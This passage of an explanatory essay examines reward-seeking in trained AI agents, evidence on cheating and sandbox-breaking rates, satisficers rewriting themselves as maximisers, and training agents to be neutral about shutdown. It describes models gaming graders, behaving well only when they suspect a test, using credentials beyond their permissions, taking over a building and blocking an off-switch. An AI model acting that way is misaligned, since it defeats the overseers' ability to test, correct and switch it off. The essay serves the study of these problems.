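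On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whether the experimenters had trained a model to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. Training the model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that the gap changed far less in a second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5.

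*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is one replication, by a participant in a training course, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained on checkable answers becomes a reward-seeker.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model cheated freely on other graded tasks. On ordinary requests, like the normal model, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly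 visible. So a habit learned in training can appear in some situations and not others, depending on whether a grader is visible.

### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

Several groups have borrowed equations from evolutionary biology to predict which traits spread during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where Δθ is how much a batch of training strengthens a behaviour, π is how common the behaviour already is, Ā is its average advantage under the reward, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. For example, a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2 gets a push of 0.02κη. One that appears in 40% of attempts gets twice that push with an advantage of only 0.1. Using measurements from before reinforcement learning began, the equation predicted whether training under a given reward would amplify or suppress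 a particular kind of misbehaviour.

If restrained behaviour is rare at the start of training, even a large reward for it may have little effect for a long time, which fits Li and Shi's advice to add demonstrations. Someone designing a penalty could measure how often the behaviour occurs at the start and how large its reward is before paying for a full training run.

Training can strengthen traits that nobody rewarded. In a simulation with a small, fully known set of actions, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked a trait that correlated with the rewarded quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, as the Price equation from evolutionary theory predicts. Suppose the agent in the cold store tends to score better when it reasons about the charge for each action, because this leads it to drop pointless actions. Training then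 strengthens that reasoning along with the restraint.

*Physics of RL* examines when reasoning about the reward would outcompete skills specific to one task. In its toy model, each attempt at a task either uses such reasoning or doesn't. Both approaches improve with practice, and whichever gets more reward becomes more common. In a single environment, reasoning about the reward can win if it starts out more effective and the task-specific skill improves slowly, or if the reasoning improves fast enough to catch up.

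Training in more environments favours reward-seeking if practice at it carries over between environments better than the local skills do. Suppose an agent trains on 200 tasks, each with its own penalty. It practises leaving the tenants' ventilation alone in only one task, but it can practise working out what the grader penalises in all 200. In the model, reward-seeking can then become dominant even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety of training needed by a roughly constant factor.

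The model assumes, among other things, that getting better at a task's local skill doesn't help a reward-seeker with the same task. Its author warns against taking the details too seriously. But the idea has since become part of a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and collaborators from several organisations. The framework splits the change in a trait's frequency into separate training pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

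The usual fix for an agent that runs right instead of collecting coins is to move the coin in some of the levels. This removes habits that worked only by coincidence, but not the strategy of finding out what the grader rewards, because that strategy scores well wherever the coin is.

Penalising reasoning might help, since a reward-seeker has to think about the grader as well as the task. *Physics of RL* leaves such penalties out. Penalties could also hide the reasoning about the grader instead of removing it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

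### Taking the penalty away

Suppose two agents train in the cold store with a charge of 1 point per action, and both learn to adjust the thermostat. One has formed a habit of adjusting it. The other works out which option will score highest and takes it. Their training records are identical, but they behave differently once the charge is gone:

| | Charge of 1 per action | No charge |
|---|---|---|
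| Agent with a habit | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| Reward-seeker | Adjusts | Takes over |

The reward-seeker has learned that actions lose it points, but not that a takeover is bad for the tenants. Without the penalty, taking over scores 12 and adjusting scores 8. Because the agent acts on what it believes about the penalty, it may take over even while the penalty still applies, if it mistakenly thinks that no one is scoring it any more.

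A reward-seeker's behaviour is harder to predict when there is no grader at all. It might imagine what a grader would have rewarded and carry on as before. Højmark and colleagues are more worried about a model that seeks reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. That model has no reason to satisfy graders who can no longer affect it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks, so a test for reward-seeking alone could miss them.

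A designer could adapt the contrastive test to check a penalty. One copy of the agent would learn that the grader penalises every action while the owners want the job done thoroughly, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy holds back and the second doesn't, the restraint depends on the grader. The designer could also keep the penalty in force after training, as Overman and Bayati do by subtracting it whenever the agent chooses an action. That protects against the penalty's removal, but not against faults in it.

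### How developers measure restraint

One way to measure restraint is to give a model a task that it usually can't complete without overstepping its permissions, and to count how often it oversteps. Anthropic did this with more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

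| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Across 1,800 scenarios, a drop from 39% to 3.1% means about 56 cases instead of about 700, which is far too large a change to be chance. Lack of skill doesn't explain the drop, because Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5.1 at finding security flaws. The newer model therefore shows much more restraint in this test, even though holding back meant leaving the task unfinished in most of the scenarios.

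The test can't show why. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. As a rough illustration, suppose a model never oversteps when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 92% of scenarios, a figure invented for this example. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean that it oversteps in about 39% of the rest, the same as Mythos 5's overall rate. A model may well hold back for reasons unrelated to suspicion, but the overall rate alone doesn't rule out that it holds back only when it suspects a test.

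Testing directly for reward-seeking has the same weakness. Højmark and colleagues show one model reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward that, and another recognising the grader's stated preference as a trap. Such models can pass a test for reward-seeking by doing what they think the grader will reward.

Another worry is that developers train their models on tests like their own, and outside measurements help address this. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company, that measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1%, and models from several other developers more than 10%. Gray Swan points out that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent meets 20 independent opportunities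 in a day, its chance of cheating at least once is 15% at a rate of 0.8% and 57% at a rate of 4.1%.

Evidence about the objective itself has to come from inside the model. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal patterns that track how easily an environment can be exploited for reward. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. A similar experiment could test restraint. If a model still stayed within its permissions after this suppression, its restraint would probably not be just a response to being graded.

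### Satisficers that become maximisers

Even if training does produce a satisficer, Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that it may not remain one. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes takes another, so the expected score is at least as high with a maximiser in charge. If the agent can easily rewrite itself but would need a complicated plan to reach its threshold, becoming a maximiser is the easier way to reach it. Building a separate maximiser works just as well and also evades many impact penalties.

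The post's title slightly overstates the case. As commenters pointed out, a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no need to become a maximiser. Armstrong replies that it has no reason to refuse either, since becoming a maximiser is also acceptable to it.

One commenter found a case in which a satisficer has a positive reason to become a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10 instead. She knows she would accept the 9 as a satisficer, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would wait for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so rewriting herself as a maximiser is the only choice that meets her threshold.

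If Sally instead chose a whole strategy before the show and stuck to it, she would plan to turn down the first prize and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong takes this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser. That is true in this example, but another commenter noted that when several strategies reach the threshold, the agent still has to choose among them by its original tie-breaking rule.

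The tie-breaking rule therefore also affects whether the agent rewrites itself. If the agent draws from a reference policy until an option qualifies, how often it rewrites itself depends on how often that policy would, and the cold store's past operators presumably never replaced the control program with a maximiser. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would be at most ten times as likely to make that change as the reference policy. Errors in copying the operators could still give the reference policy a small chance of making it, and an agent that becomes a maximiser once may stay one.

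One repair is to require that the expected score never drop below the threshold again. Armstrong points out that the agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off, since its expectations can't fall if it learns nothing new.

Armstrong's later post *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) describes a class of agents that generally have no reason to become maximisers. They maximise f(E), where E is the expected score and the function f rises in some places and falls in others. One example is an agent with an aspiration of 8, whose objective can be written as −(E − 8)². In the cold store, replacing itself with a maximiser of the proxy score would raise E to 12 and lower its objective from 0 to −16, so it has a reason to stay as it is.

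Like a KL penalty, this objective can rank a mixture above each of its parts, so no utility function could replace it. A stable agent can still be unsafe, because it can meet its aspiration by sometimes taking over the building.

### Whether agents that don't maximise can be exploited

A more general argument is that any sufficiently capable agent will end up maximising expected utility, because an agent that doesn't will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers rebuilding to adjusting, adjusting to waiting, and waiting to rebuilding. If it will give up 1 point for each swap to something it prefers, three swaps return it to its original option with 3 fewer points. Capable agents should avoid losses like this, so they should behave as expected-utility maximisers. If the argument worked, restraint that depends on not maximising would tend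 to disappear as agents improved.

The philosopher Adam Bales replies that the argument fails as it stands, although its failure points towards more careful arguments that may be better. Bales also suggests that a formal model of how an advanced agent decides can matter less than what goals, if any, the agent is likely to develop. The argument has a practical gap too, because an agent is guaranteed to lose only if somebody who knows its preferences offers it the right trades in the right order, and an agent that runs a warehouse may never meet such a person.

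Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, focuses on agents with incomplete preferences, which have no preference between some pairs of options. Suppose an agent prefers running for a year with 10% energy savings to running for a year with 9% savings, but has no preference between either of these and running for only a month. It might swap the year with 10% savings for the month, then swap the month for the year with 9% savings, losing 1 percentage point of savings for nothing.

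Thornley replies that the agent can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it has turned down the year with 10% savings, it refuses the year with 9%, so the series of trades no longer harms it. It still has no preference between a year and a month. The agent needs to remember what it has turned down, but that is a much weaker requirement than maximising a utility function.

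### Training an agent to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley has also tried to train agents of this type. The aim is an agent that works well however long it runs but has no preference about how long that is, so that it has no reason to resist being switched off. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. They want an agent that has preferences between courses of events of the same length but not between courses of different lengths. Such preferences cannot be represented as maximising the expectation of a single utility function.

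The agents move around small grids and collect coins. Each run ends in shutdown after a fixed number of steps unless the agent presses a button that delays it. In one grid the run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in the short run and 3 in the long one, so an ordinary reward for coins would teach the agent to delay shutdown every time.

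The alternative, called DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories), pays less for run lengths that the agent has chosen often. The agent plays a series of runs in the same grid, and in run number i it receives, for a coin of value c,

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs. The exponent measures how far the agent has over-used this length, since (i − 1)/k is how many times the agent would have chosen it if it had used all lengths equally.

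A series of two runs shows why this favours random choice. If λ = 0.9 and the agent always collects the best coins available, the first run gives a reward of 1. The second gives 0.949 if it has the same length as the first and 1.054 if it doesn't. An agent that chooses the long run with probability p each time chooses the same length twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is smallest when p is 1/2. Choosing each length with equal probability therefore earns an average total of 2.001, while always choosing the same length earns 1.949. Thornley and colleagues prove more generally that when a series has more than one run, any policy that maximises the expected return collects as much as possible for each length and chooses between lengths with equal probability.

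This result depends on the agent not knowing which run it is in. If it knew, it would earn 2.054 by choosing a long run first and a short one second, with no randomness. An advanced agent might pick up clues that the grids don't contain, such as a clock or traces of its earlier runs.

The hidden record also explains how maximising a reward can produce an agent that isn't a simple maximiser. Once the state includes the lengths of earlier runs, DReST is an ordinary reward and passes the rewriting test. The training algorithm still searches for the highest return, but the agent doesn't observe those lengths, so it does best by randomising between short and long runs. Its choices then fit no utility function that ranks one above the other.

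Thornley and colleagues trained agents in nine grids with REINFORCE, a basic method that adjusts action probabilities directly. They measured usefulness as the average fraction of available coins the agent collected, given the length of its run. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two lengths, 0.47 bits for a 90–10 split and zero if the agent always chooses the same one. The DReST agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and needed few extra runs to collect coins as effectively as agents trained on an ordinary reward.

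Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained this way wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because real actions only change the *probabilities* of different run lengths. Suppose the cold store's agent will score 8 if people switch it off after a day and 240 if it runs for a month, and each is equally likely. Blocking the off-switch would make the month 99% likely but lower the score by 1 point either way. An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch because that raises its average score from 124 to 236.7. The neutral agent compares 8 with 7 for a day and 240 with 239 for a month. Blocking gives a lower score in both cases, so it leaves the switch alone. This relies on resistance lowering the score at least slightly, since neutrality alone doesn't rule out resistance that leaves the score unchanged.

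Thornley and colleagues warn that an agent that actively favours short runs might give something up to hasten its own shutdown, even though it may seem the more restrained choice. One way it could hasten shutdown is by behaving badly on purpose. An agent with Pihlakas's proposed squared penalty could favour short runs, because its reward is never above zero and an earlier end leaves less time to lose points.

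Whether an agent resists shutdown can also depend on the training algorithm. Thornley and colleagues cite an earlier gridworld test in which an agent trained with Rainbow allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C learned to resist it. DReST needs an algorithm that can learn random policies, which rules out standard methods that estimate the value of each action and take the best.

The agents in these grids are tables of action probabilities and have no beliefs about a grader. A language model trained on the same reward might randomise only because it believed someone was counting its choices.
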